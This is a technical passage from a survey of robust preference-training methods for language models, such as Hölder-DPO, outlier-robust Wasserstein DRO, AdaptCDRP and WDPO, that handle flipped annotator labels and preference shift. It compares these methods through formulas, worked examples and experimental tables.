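*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses a stricter definition of robustness, based on the influence function, which measures how fast the learned parameters move as the share of flipped labels rises from zero. A method is *redescending* if this influence goes to zero as the flipped labels become increasingly wrong, meaning that the margin on the flipped pairs goes to minus infinity. In ordinary DPO, the gradient weight on such a pair approaches 1, so its influence doesn't vanish.

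Hölder-DPO replaces the logistic loss with

$$\ell_{\text{H}}=-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}+\gamma\,p^{1+\gamma},\qquad p=\sigma(m),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant, 2 by default. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of flipped pairs is then proportional to the average of $p^\gamma$ times the ordinary DPO gradient. If the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change at a bounded rate, the factor $p^\gamma$ takes this to zero.

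The table compares the pull of a pair under four methods, with $\tau=\beta'=1$ and $\gamma=2$. Each column is scaled so that a pair with a margin of 0 has a pull of 0.5.

| Margin | Ordinary training | KLDPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 10.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In Hölder-DPO, a label that the model contradicts with a margin of −3 has almost no influence on training. At a margin of −1, the label still has more than half of the maximum influence, so the redescending property offers little protection against errors on close pairs, which are probably the most common kind.

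Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier DPO variant, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. The table suggests that Dr. DPO is, since its pull also fades. Their proof divides each flipped pair's weight by the average over *flipped pairs alone*, so these weights average 1 however improbable the labels are. Dr. DPO's loss divides by the average over all pairs. With that average, a flipped pair's weight does go to zero, so Dr. DPO is redescending too.

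The influence function only describes what happens when very few labels are wrong. To handle a large share of flipped labels, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that $p^\gamma$ is close to zero on average over those labels, where $p$ is the probability the true model gives a label. With $\gamma=2$, a flipped pair at a margin of −3 has $p^\gamma=0.002$, which fits the assumption well. At a margin of −1 the value is 0.07, and for a tie it is 0.25.

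### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Hölder-DPO also produces an estimate of the share of mislabelled pairs, without any clean data. The idea is that a method which ignores flipped pairs only has to fit the clean share of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by an extra scale factor and solve for its best value, which should equal the clean share. Computed directly from the data, this factor is never below 1, so it would never report any errors. They correct it by multiplying by the model's average probability $\bar p$, which gives

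$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{0,\;1-\bar p\,\frac{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma}}\right\}.$$

(The published formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, so it would never return a positive share.) The trainer then flags the share $\hat\varepsilon$ of pairs with the lowest $p_i$ as mislabelled.

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, the estimate is exact. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the estimate is 18%, still close. But the formula measures how unevenly the model's confidence is spread. Suppose every label is correct, and the model gives half of them a probability of 95% and the other half, on closer pairs, 55%. The estimate is then 12%, and the trainer would flag 12% of the data only because some choices were hard.

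Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate on pairs of film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. With $\gamma=2$, the estimated share was 24%, and 93% of the flagged pairs had been flipped, so the method found about 55% of the errors. With $\gamma=6$, the estimate was 41% and the precision was 83%, so it found about 86% of the errors. A trainer who doesn't know the true share has no obvious way to tell which estimate is closer.

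On the original Anthropic-HH data, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every method tested, as judged by GPT-4. Ordinary DPO trained on the remaining pairs did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset, so Hölder-DPO may be at least as useful for cleaning data as for training the final model.

### Rare preferences look like errors

Down-weighting treats a rare but sincere preference the same as a mistake, as Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge. Their method assumes that the majority is right and that dissent is noise. Where minority views matter, they recommend distributionally robust methods instead.

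In one example of a detected error from Fujisawa and colleagues, a user in an Anthropic-HH conversation asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both answers help, and the annotator preferred the vaguer one. The researchers count this as a flipped label because the other answer is more helpful. But an annotator worried about the person being spied on would have had a good reason to choose the vaguer answer. A developer who deletes such pairs may be deleting deliberate judgements about safety.

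When many people vote on the same pair, Dr. DPO with $\beta'$ above 1 multiplies the log-odds of the majority's answer by $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$. In the earlier example, where 74% of the recorded votes favour answer A, setting $\beta'=2$ doubles the log-odds, and the model gives A an 89% chance. At $\beta'=1$ or below, the best margin is infinite, so even a 51% majority would push the model towards certainty. Hölder-DPO has the same problem at its default $\gamma=2$. At $\gamma=1$, however, its loss is equivalent to squared error on the probabilities, and the model learns the recorded 74%. The table gives the expected logistic losses. For the last row, training stops when the model reaches 99%.

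| Method | Chance the model gives A | Loss if 90% truly prefer A | Loss if the recorded 74% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 89% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$, or Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$ | 99% | 0.47 | 1.20 |

With $\beta'=2$, Dr. DPO almost exactly undoes a flip rate of 20%, but only by coincidence, since it would sharpen the vote by the same amount if annotators had made no errors. The default settings overshoot in both columns. Overshooting matters less to a developer who only needs the model to rank answers, because the majority's answer still comes first. This may be why the published tests look much better than these losses.

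### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

A trainer who has wrong labels and also expects users to differ from annotators might want to discard some of the data and draw a ball around the rest. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, build both steps into one distance. In their contamination model, the clean distribution first shifts by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$. An adversary then replaces up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the data with anything at all. The objective is

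$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal G:\;W^{\varepsilon}(\hat P_N,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Q}[\ell_\theta(\xi)].$$

$W^\varepsilon$ is the Wasserstein distance that remains after replacing the share $\varepsilon$ of the data that must be moved farthest. The set $\mathcal G$ contains the distributions that the trainer considers plausible for clean data, typically those with a variance of at most 1 in every direction.

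In the earlier example, with ratings of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 70, the distribution of the four sensible ratings lies at an ordinary Wasserstein distance of 12.6 from the recorded one. A ball wide enough to include it would also allow every rating to shift by 12.6. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the outlier-robust distance is zero, so a small radius is enough. The limit on the variance rules out distributions that keep a fifth of their weight at 70.

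The guarantee limits the excess risk on clean data. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1 and data with $d$ dimensions, it is at most a constant times

$$L\,(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}),$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the best model's loss changes as the data move. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, and that outliers can make the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein DRO infinite. If the loss depends on the data only through $k$ linear features, $k$ replaces $d$. (The version of this that they can compute efficiently assumes that the outliers were added to the clean data and did not replace any of it.) In their tests on simple regression and classification tasks, the method did better than ordinary Wasserstein DRO when the data contained outliers.

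A reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features has $k=1$, because its loss depends only on the margin. If its weight vector has length 2 and a fifth of the data is bad, the bound is about 0.9, even with $\rho=0$ and leaving out the constant. Random guessing has a loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee is useless at flip rates like this.

The method also adjusts the model's confidence in the wrong direction when flipped labels are the only problem. In the 74% example, if the prompts and answers stay fixed, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0, the method allows exactly the same preference rates as the label-only ball of radius 0.2. Like that ball, it therefore makes the model less confident when the model should become more confident.

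The dual problem explains why. For a slightly modified distance that only allows the removal of data, Nietert and colleagues show that the robust loss equals

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\left\{\lambda_1 s^2+\lambda_2\rho^p+\operatorname{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\sup_\xi\big(\ell(\xi)-\lambda_1\|\xi-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|\xi-Z\|^p\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

$Z$ is a recorded example, $z_0$ is a robust estimate of the centre of the clean data, and $s^2$ is a limit on the average squared distance from that centre. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples, so it *drops the examples with the lowest values*. The term with $\lambda_1$ lowers the value of examples far from the centre, so a rating of 70 can lose its influence. An ordinary pair with a flipped label is not far from the centre, so the term does little to lower its value. Without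 that term and at $\rho=0$, the method applied to the earlier dataset of five margins (3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1) would drop the pair with margin 3 and keep the suspicious pair with margin −1. The average loss would rise from 0.46 to 0.56.

To match the guarantee, the trainer also needs to know the size of the Wasserstein shift and at least one of $\varepsilon$ and the variance limit, up to constant factors. Upper bounds on all three are enough for a weaker guarantee.

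### Repairing the data before drawing the ball

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO is better suited to outliers that appear after training than to those in the training data. They prove that as $\rho$ goes to zero, it becomes a variant of CVaR, which is sensitive to outliers in the training data.

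They treat contamination and distribution shift as separate problems, as Blanchet and colleagues recommend. In their contamination model, an adversary looks at a clean sample and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it with arbitrary examples. After training, the clean distribution shifts by at most $\rho$ in Wasserstein distance. The ball is therefore centred on the clean distribution, which the trainer never sees. The objective reduces to ordinary robust statistics when there is no shift, and to ordinary Wasserstein DRO when there is no contamination.

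Their algorithm covers linear models whose loss is convex and has a bounded slope, including logistic regression. The ball allows only the features to change, so it amounts to the familiar penalty $\rho$ times the size of the weights. The remaining difficulty is to minimise the average clean loss from dirty data. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Give each example a number $b_i$ that approximates the slope of its loss at the model's current score.
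2. Estimate the average of $b_i x_i$, where $x_i$ are the features, with a robust method that limits the effect of extreme values.
3. Update the model with this estimate and the penalty.
4. Update the numbers $b_i$, using the raw data.

If the features have a variance of at most $s^2$ in every direction and the loss has a slope of at most 1, the resulting model comes within a constant times $s\,\|\theta^*\|\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best value of the robust objective, where $\theta^*$ are the best weights. This error bound does not grow with the number of features $d$, but the required sample does, roughly as $d\log d/\varepsilon$. With 768 features and 10% bad data ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), that is about 51,000 examples before constants. Because the bound scales with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, halving it requires reducing the contamination to a quarter of its original level.

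The proof makes no assumptions about the labels, so flipped labels count as contamination and the guarantee covers them. But the repair step looks for extreme values of $b_i x_i$, and a wrong label on a pair with ordinary features rarely produces one. Li and colleagues' method therefore protects well against a few examples with extreme feature values, but for random flips it probably behaves much like ordinary training with a weight penalty. The Wasserstein ball also doesn't help if users' preferences differ from the annotators', because it gives every label change an infinite transport cost.

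DORO, an earlier method that Li and colleagues discuss, might suit flipped labels better. It looks for the share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data with the lowest robust loss and applies a divergence ball only to that part. It can therefore drop a high-loss pair before the opponent puts extra weight on it. Its algorithm has no guarantee on the error or the running time. It also shares the weakness of Dr. DPO, since a rare preference has a high loss too.

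### When the noise process is known

Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, assume that the trainer knows how the noise arises, though not which examples it affected. Let $T$ be the operation that turns a clean distribution into the noisy one. Their set of distributions is

$$\big\{Q:\;W\big(T(Q),\hat P_N\big)\le\rho\big\}.$$

It contains every clean distribution that the noise would turn into one close to the recorded data. Hsieh and Gan study measurements with independent additive noise, but the same idea applies to label flips. With a recorded rate of 74%, a flip rate of 0.2 and a radius of 0.05, the set contains the true rates from 0.82 to 0.98. The robust model gives A an 82% chance and has an expected loss of 0.35 at the true rate of 90%. With an ordinary ball of the same radius around the recorded 74%, the model gives A a 69% chance and has an expected loss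 of 0.45 at the same true rate.

This is close to the earlier advice to correct the centre first, but here the noise also widens the ball. At a flip rate of $f$, a radius of $\rho$ around the recorded rate becomes $\rho/(1-2f)$ around the clean rate. With $f=0.4$ the radius is five times as large, which is appropriate because labels this noisy carry little information.

Hsieh and Gan prove a guarantee for finite samples. If the ball around the noisy data is large enough to contain the true noisy distribution with 95% probability, the model's true performance is at least as good as its worst-case value with at least that probability. They also prove that the method converges to the best clean solution as the data grow and the radius shrinks, provided the noise doesn't erase too much information. For flipped labels, this condition is that the flip rate isn't one half.

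The "blessing" in their title refers to a further theorem that modelling the noise gives a worst-case value at least as good as treating the noisy data as clean, provided the noise leaves the average unchanged. Label flips don't meet this condition because they pull every rate towards 50%, but in the example above, modelling them still gives a worst-case value at least as good.

In their experiment, Hsieh and Gan divided transmission power among three types of mobile user, with 70 to 90 observations per base station. They scaled the data to lie between 0 and 1, assumed uniform noise of up to 0.01 in either direction, and varied the radius from 0.01 to 0.1. Accounting for the noise raised total utility. The result provides little evidence about preference data because the noise was so small and the experiment involved no labels.

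The method depends on describing the noise correctly. If the trainer assumes a flip rate of 0.3 in the 74% example, no clean distribution could produce a recorded rate above 70%. With a radius of 0.03 the set is empty, so the trainer can at least tell that something is wrong. The trainer gets no such warning if the assumed rate is too low.

### Choosing a method

If users may also differ from the annotators, the trainer can deal with the wrong labels first and then draw a Wasserstein ball with its own radius around the resulting distribution.

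| What the trainer knows | What to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The flip rate | A noise correction such as rDPO, with a small ball for the remaining uncertainty | Too high a rate turns sincere dissent into certainty |
| The noise process, such as separate flip rates for different annotators | A ball over the clean distributions, as in Hsieh and Gan | A wrong description puts the ball in the wrong place |
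| The correct labels for a small random sample | The sample to estimate the flip rate, or to choose $\beta'$ or $\gamma$ | The people who checked the sample may not judge as users would |
| Nothing | Hölder-DPO to flag pairs for people to judge again, or Dr. DPO if nobody can | Rare preferences look like errors |

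## Evidence from classification with noisy annotators

Image classification is a convenient test for methods that deal with wrong labels, because researchers can corrupt known training labels at a chosen rate and measure accuracy on test images with correct labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, Yi and Wang, 2024) provides the most thorough test of a Wasserstein ball in this setting. Its method, AdaptCDRP, first estimates the true labels, then draws the ball around that estimate, rather than around the raw labels, to allow for errors in the estimate.

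### How AdaptCDRP works

The estimate of an image's true label combines the annotators' labels with a classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 30% chance of showing a cat and a 70% chance of showing a dog. An annotator who labels 80% of cats and 10% of dogs as "cat" then labels this photograph "cat". The weights are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for a cat and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for a dog, so the chance of a cat is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%.

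The training procedure is as follows:

1. Train two classifiers for 20 to 40 passes through the data, using the majority label of each image.
2. Keep the images with the lowest loss, as a share of the data equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. Treat their majority labels as correct and count how often annotators confuse each class with each other class.
3. Estimate the true-label probabilities of every image, as in the cat example.
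4. If the likeliest class is at least $C$ times as probable as the runner-up, adopt it as the image's label. Otherwise leave the image out.
5. Train each classifier on the labels that the other one produced, using the robust loss. Update the penalty $\lambda$ with a single step and return to step 3.

In theory, the ball can be centred on the estimated probabilities, but in practice step 4 centres it on hard labels for the images that look clear. As published, step 2 also cannot detect confusions on images with only one vote, because that vote is the majority label. Using the method on such data requires comparing the votes with something else, such as the classifier's own prediction.

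Only labels can move within the ball, and every change of label has the same cost. Let $P_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that image $i$ belongs to class $j$, and $\psi_{ij}$ the probability that the model gives to that class. Changing the label from $j$ to the class that the model considers least likely raises the loss by

$$a_{ij}=\log\frac{\psi_{ij}}{\min_k\psi_{ik}}.$$

If a change costs 1 and the radius is $\rho$, the robust loss is

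$$\frac1n\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(-\log\psi_{ij})\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{(i,j)\in S}P_{ij}\,a_{ij},$$

up to a remainder that shrinks like $1/n$. The set $S$ contains the entries with the largest $a_{ij}$, added in order until their probabilities use up the budget of $\rho n$ labels. In words, the robust loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the model's most confident predictions. With two classes, $a_{ij}$ is the margin whenever the margin is positive, so this is the label-only ball with a shared budget.

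With more than two classes, the equal costs make the opponent rather unrealistic. If a model gives "cat" 90%, "dog" 9% and "lorry" 1%, relabelling a cat as a dog raises the loss by 2.3, and as a lorry by 4.5. The opponent therefore chooses "lorry", although human annotators would confuse cats with dogs. A transport cost based on the confusions counted in step 2 would describe annotators' errors better.

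Guo and colleagues also derive the best prediction for a single image with two possible classes. For the logistic loss, it gives the likelier class its estimated probability minus $\rho$, but never less than one half. This is essentially the same as the best prediction with a ball around the overall preference rate.

### Accuracy with noisy labels

Guo and colleagues simulated five annotators for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The annotators' errors depended on the image, and the researchers kept one randomly chosen label per image for training. Four other datasets had human labels. The table gives mean test accuracy (%) over five runs. The best rival is the most accurate of the other methods compared, which include label aggregation, models of individual annotators and filtering out suspicious images.

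| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training on majority labels | Best rival | AdaptCDRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 20% | 80.9 | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | About 35% | 76.1 | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | About 50% | 69.7 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | About 20% | 51.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | About 35% | 44.8 | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | About 50% | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10N (human) | 9% | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
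| CIFAR-100N (human) | 40% | 46.3 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Animal-10N (human) | 8% | 79.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| LabelMe (human) | Not stated | 79.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 |

With simulated labelling errors on CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points as the error rate rose from 20% to 50%, compared with 11 points for ordinary training. With human labels, its lead over the best competing method was about one point or less, and on LabelMe the lead was well within the standard error. The lead may be smaller because real annotators' mistakes are harder to model than simulated ones, although two of the human-labelled datasets also had few errors to correct.

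A second experiment varied the number of votes per CIFAR-10 image, drawn from 30 simulated annotators. (The one-vote results are identical to those above, so they probably come from the experiment with five annotators.)

| Votes per image | Majority label, 20% errors | AdaptCDRP, 20% errors | Majority label, 50% errors | AdaptCDRP, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 86.6 |
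| 3 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 74.3 | 88.4 |
| 9 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 |

With nine votes from fairly careful annotators, taking the majority label works almost as well as AdaptCDRP. AdaptCDRP is most useful when votes are few or annotators are unreliable.

### How much of this is due to the ball?

Most of the improvement seems to come from working out which labels are wrong. At the 50% error rate, Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss images for each other to train on, reached 81.3% accuracy without a Wasserstein ball. Its gain over ordinary training was about two thirds of AdaptCDRP's.

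Another comparison combines AdaptCDRP with other methods of estimating annotators' confusions. The strongest of these, BayesianIDNT, is an earlier method by the same three researchers. At the 20% error rate on CIFAR-10, it reached 86.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AdaptCDRP. On CIFAR-100N, it reached 51.1% alone and 53.1% with AdaptCDRP. Better estimation therefore added about 5 points over ordinary training on majority labels in each case, and AdaptCDRP added another 1 to 2. This further gain includes the effect of the filtering in step 4, so it doesn't measure the ball's effect alone. On CIFAR-10, it was also hardly larger than the standard errors.

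AdaptCDRP added much more to a weaker estimator, TraceReg, which learns annotators' confusions together with the classifier. It raised accuracy from 80.7% to 87.7% on the same CIFAR-10 labels. The Wasserstein ball can't account for most of that gain unless it helps much more when the estimate is poor.

Only the sweep over the radius varies the ball by itself. Guo and colleagues report relatively low accuracy when the radius is near zero and a decline when it gets too large, so the ball does contribute something. But they searched only below 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and below 0.01 for CIFAR-100. If the distance between different labels is 1 and the Wasserstein order is 1, fewer than a tenth of the labels can change, even in the experiments where annotators got half of them wrong. The ball covers errors left over after the repair, as the earlier calculations suggested.

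Part of AdaptCDRP's gain must come from reducing ordinary overfitting, through its two networks or its penalty on confidence, rather than from handling wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong, it reached 60.2% accuracy, while ordinary training on entirely correct labels reached 58.8%. Correcting every wrong label could not have raised ordinary training above 58.8%.

### Robust logistic regression was not tested on flipped labels

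Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues did not inject label noise in any of their experiments. They compared ordinary logistic regression with two robust versions, one that treats labels as exact ($\kappa=\infty$) and one that lets them flip with a penalty of $\kappa=1$. The table shows average test accuracy over 100 random trials.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Labels exact | Labels may flip |
|---|---|---|---|
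| Ionosphere | 84.8 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| Handwritten 5 or 6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

Allowing flips added between 0.3 and 1 point every time. It also reduced the average of the worst losses by 4% to 43%, as one would expect from a penalty on confident predictions. On the Ionosphere radar data, allowing flips widened the range of radii that worked well, so the radius needs less careful tuning. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues attribute this to the allowance for uncertain labels. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many labels in these datasets are wrong, and an extra penalty can reduce overfitting even if all of them are right.

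One of their simulations suggests that the method would struggle with realistic flip rates. With 100 training examples and ten features, a radius of 0.1 pushed all the weights to about zero, so the model gave each label a 50% chance for every example. At $\kappa=1$, that radius is only large enough to cover a flip rate of 10%. The opponent could also use it to change the features, and the true relationship between features and labels was fairly weak. Frogner and colleagues saw the same collapse on the breast cancer data.

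### Studies that did corrupt labels

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, flipped up to 30% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. They used robust satisficing, a close relative of Wasserstein DRO. The trainer sets a target for the loss, then minimises how fast the expected loss can rise above it per unit of Wasserstein distance. Their method generally beat ordinary training, but at one setting of its tuning parameter ($\lambda=1.15$) it did worse when flip rates were high, so the wrong amount of robustness can make label noise more harmful.

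A version for neural networks was also tested on nine medical image datasets, without added label noise. Accuracy rose on seven of them, but the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks examples, fell slightly on eight. This is a reason for caution with reward models, which are used mainly for ranking.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) tests the method on images of digits, swapping labels between digits that look alike, such as 3, 5 and 8. The experiment also damaged the images by blanking out regions or adding noise. Wasserstein DRO beat ordinary training at every swap probability, but its lead shrank as more labels were swapped. This suggests that the method helped mainly with the damaged images, although any swapped labels in the test data would also shrink the differences between methods.

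The choice of loss can matter more than whether the Wasserstein ball allows label flips. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) minimise the worst-case share of wrong predictions instead of a logistic loss. The transport cost they use for illustration doesn't let labels change, but for a linear classifier the problem still becomes one of minimising a *ramp loss*. This loss resists wrong labels because every misclassified example counts as 1, however far it is from the boundary. A correctly classified example counts for less the further it is from the boundary, down to zero.

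The ramp loss stops growing once a point is far enough on the wrong side, so a wrong label does not influence training when the model confidently predicts the other class, much as in Hölder-DPO. In tests with mislabelled points, it was more robust than the hinge loss, which keeps growing. With a logistic loss, the same Wasserstein ball would only give the familiar penalty on the weights. The ramp loss is not convex, but standard descent methods still appeared to find the best solution in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments.

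### What carries over to preference pairs

The basic method of AdaptCDRP applies directly to preference pairs with several votes. The trainer can combine the votes with a reward model's prediction, then define a small Wasserstein ball around the result in which only the labels vary. If each vote has an annotator ID, the trainer can also estimate a separate flip rate for each annotator.

However, the estimate assumes that every example has one true label, which is reasonable for a photograph of a cat but not for a matter of taste. Suppose annotators flip a fifth of labels and ten votes on a pair split 6–4. If one answer must be right and both were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. With 100 votes and the same split, the odds are over a trillion to one. If people sincerely differ, the share who prefer that answer, after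 correcting for flipped labels, is 67% for any number of votes with that split. A ball of radius 0.1 around 94% reaches down only to 84%, so it excludes the corrected share. For divisive pairs, the ball should be centred on the corrected share instead.

The results with one vote per image are encouraging, since most preference datasets also have one vote per pair. But the votes alone helped little. A classical method that infers true labels only from them reached 81.2% on CIFAR-10 at the 20% error rate, barely more than the 80.9% from ordinary training. The useful information came from the classifier, which had seen thousands of other images of each class. A reward model can provide similar information only if it learns from other pairs what makes an answer better. The correction would therefore not remove a bias that most annotators share.

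The highest error rates in ten-class problems don't carry over to two-class problems. When half the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, the correct class still gets half the labels and the other nine share the rest, but with only two classes, flipping half the labels leaves no information.

Hanselle and colleagues tested several robust methods on images and preference pairs, without adding label noise. Their Wasserstein ball allowed only the inputs to change. On photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, it reduced the error rate from 25.1% to 19.5%, more than any other single method. For preferences, they trained a reward model on pairs about helpfulness and tested it on pairs about harmlessness. Ordinary training got 49.0% of these wrong, label smoothing 48.0% and Wasserstein DRO 40.1%. Adding random noise to the inputs did slightly better, at 38.8%. These figures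 are for settings chosen on data like the training data. The results are evidence about shift after training, but provide little evidence about wrong labels.

All these experiments test a classifier on a fixed set of examples, which it can't influence. A language model trained on preferences generates new answers, and may drift towards those that a flawed reward model scores too highly. Good accuracy under label noise therefore doesn't guarantee good generated text.

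## Evidence from preference training of language models

Most experiments that train language models with a Wasserstein ball leave the training labels unchanged and test the models after changing the criterion, the prompts or the task. Only one set of experiments flips training labels. The table sorts the tests by what the researchers changed. The tests in the last two rows do not use a Wasserstein ball, but they help to interpret the others.

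| Experiment | What changed | Where the labels came from | Robust methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO, emotions | The criterion, after training | An emotion classifier | Wasserstein and KL balls |
| WDPO, ArmoRM | The criterion, after training | A reward model | Wasserstein and KL balls |
| WDPO, leaderboard | The task, after training | A reward model | Wasserstein and KL balls |
| TPO, emotions | Groups, prompts and criterion, after training | An emotion classifier | Wasserstein balls, Dr. DPO |
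| TPO, flipped labels | Labels, before training | An emotion classifier | Label-only Wasserstein ball, rDPO, Dr. DPO |
| DPO-PRO | Preference rates, before training | A reward model or a language-model judge | Chi-squared ball, Dr. DPO |
| Content-dependent flips | Labels, before training | Existing preference datasets | Label smoothing, rDPO and others |

### From fear to anger

The first test in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* uses GPT-2 and a collection of short texts that express emotions. The researchers trained a classifier to score each text for five emotions. GPT-2 then wrote two continuations of the first four tokens of each text, and a weighted average of the anger and fear scores determined which continuation counted as better. In training, the weights were 0.1 for anger and 0.9 for fear. For the evaluation, they gradually shifted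 weight from fear to anger.

DPO scored best when the evaluation was close to the training mixture, but its score fell considerably as the evaluation gave more weight to anger. WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level over the whole range and beat DPO once the evaluation had moved away from that mixture, as robust methods should. The result was the same when the researchers multiplied the two scores instead of averaging them.

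The training labels may have been quite noisy, but the researchers did not vary the amount of noise, so the test does not show how the methods cope with it. According to the main text, they drew the labels at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Each emotion score lies between 0 and 1, so two mixed scores differ by at most 1, and the formula gives the higher-scoring text at most a 73% chance of being preferred. On average, at least 27% of the labels would then favour the lower-scoring text. The appendix, however, describes the choice as if the scores alone decided it.

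The second test uses LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 objectives. The researchers trained on an equal mixture of two objectives and evaluated the model on four single objectives and ArmoRM's overall score. They did this for three training mixtures, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures every time.

One of the three mixtures consisted of correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five measures. WDPO and KLDPO therefore beat DPO even on the objectives they had trained on. Protection against shift usually lowers performance slightly where nothing has shifted, so an improvement there suggests that the robust methods also reduced ordinary overfitting. All models in this test trained for four epochs (passes through the data), whereas DPO did best after two in the paper's leaderboard experiment.

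### Scores on a public leaderboard

For the third test, the researchers had each model write ten answers to every prompt in HelpSteer2, used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs. They then tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with checkable answers. Where the WDPO paper reports several settings of a robust method, the table shows the one that did best at following instructions.

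| Model and method | Instructions (IFEval) | Reasoning (BBH) | Maths (MATH) | Science (GPQA) | Stories (MuSR) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO after two epochs | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, WDPO | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B, KLDPO | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
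| 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

WDPO clearly improved only instruction following. KLDPO improved it more, even though a KL ball cannot flip a label, and also more than doubled the maths score of the 3B model. These results therefore give no reason to prefer a Wasserstein ball. The researchers did not run WDPO on the 8B model.

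The DPO baseline also looks weak. In the WDPO paper, the 8B model solved 3% of the maths problems after DPO. In *TPO*, a different group's DPO run on the same base model reached 19.5% in maths and 75.4% in instruction following, about the same as KLDPO in the WDPO paper. The scores are not strictly comparable because the two groups used different prompts and settings. The WDPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value in *TPO*, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift further from its reference. With DPO, the 8B model's instruction-following score in the WDPO paper fell from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four. Some of the robust methods' advantage may therefore come from limiting the damage caused by overtraining.

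### A replication with mixed results

*TPO* repeats the test with fear and anger on two newer models and includes WDPO among the baselines. Each model generated eight continuations per prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. Anger had a weight of 0.2 in training and 0.8 under preference shift. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

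| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, no shift | Qwen2.5-0.5B, preference shift | LLaMA-3.2-1B, no shift | LLaMA-3.2-1B, preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
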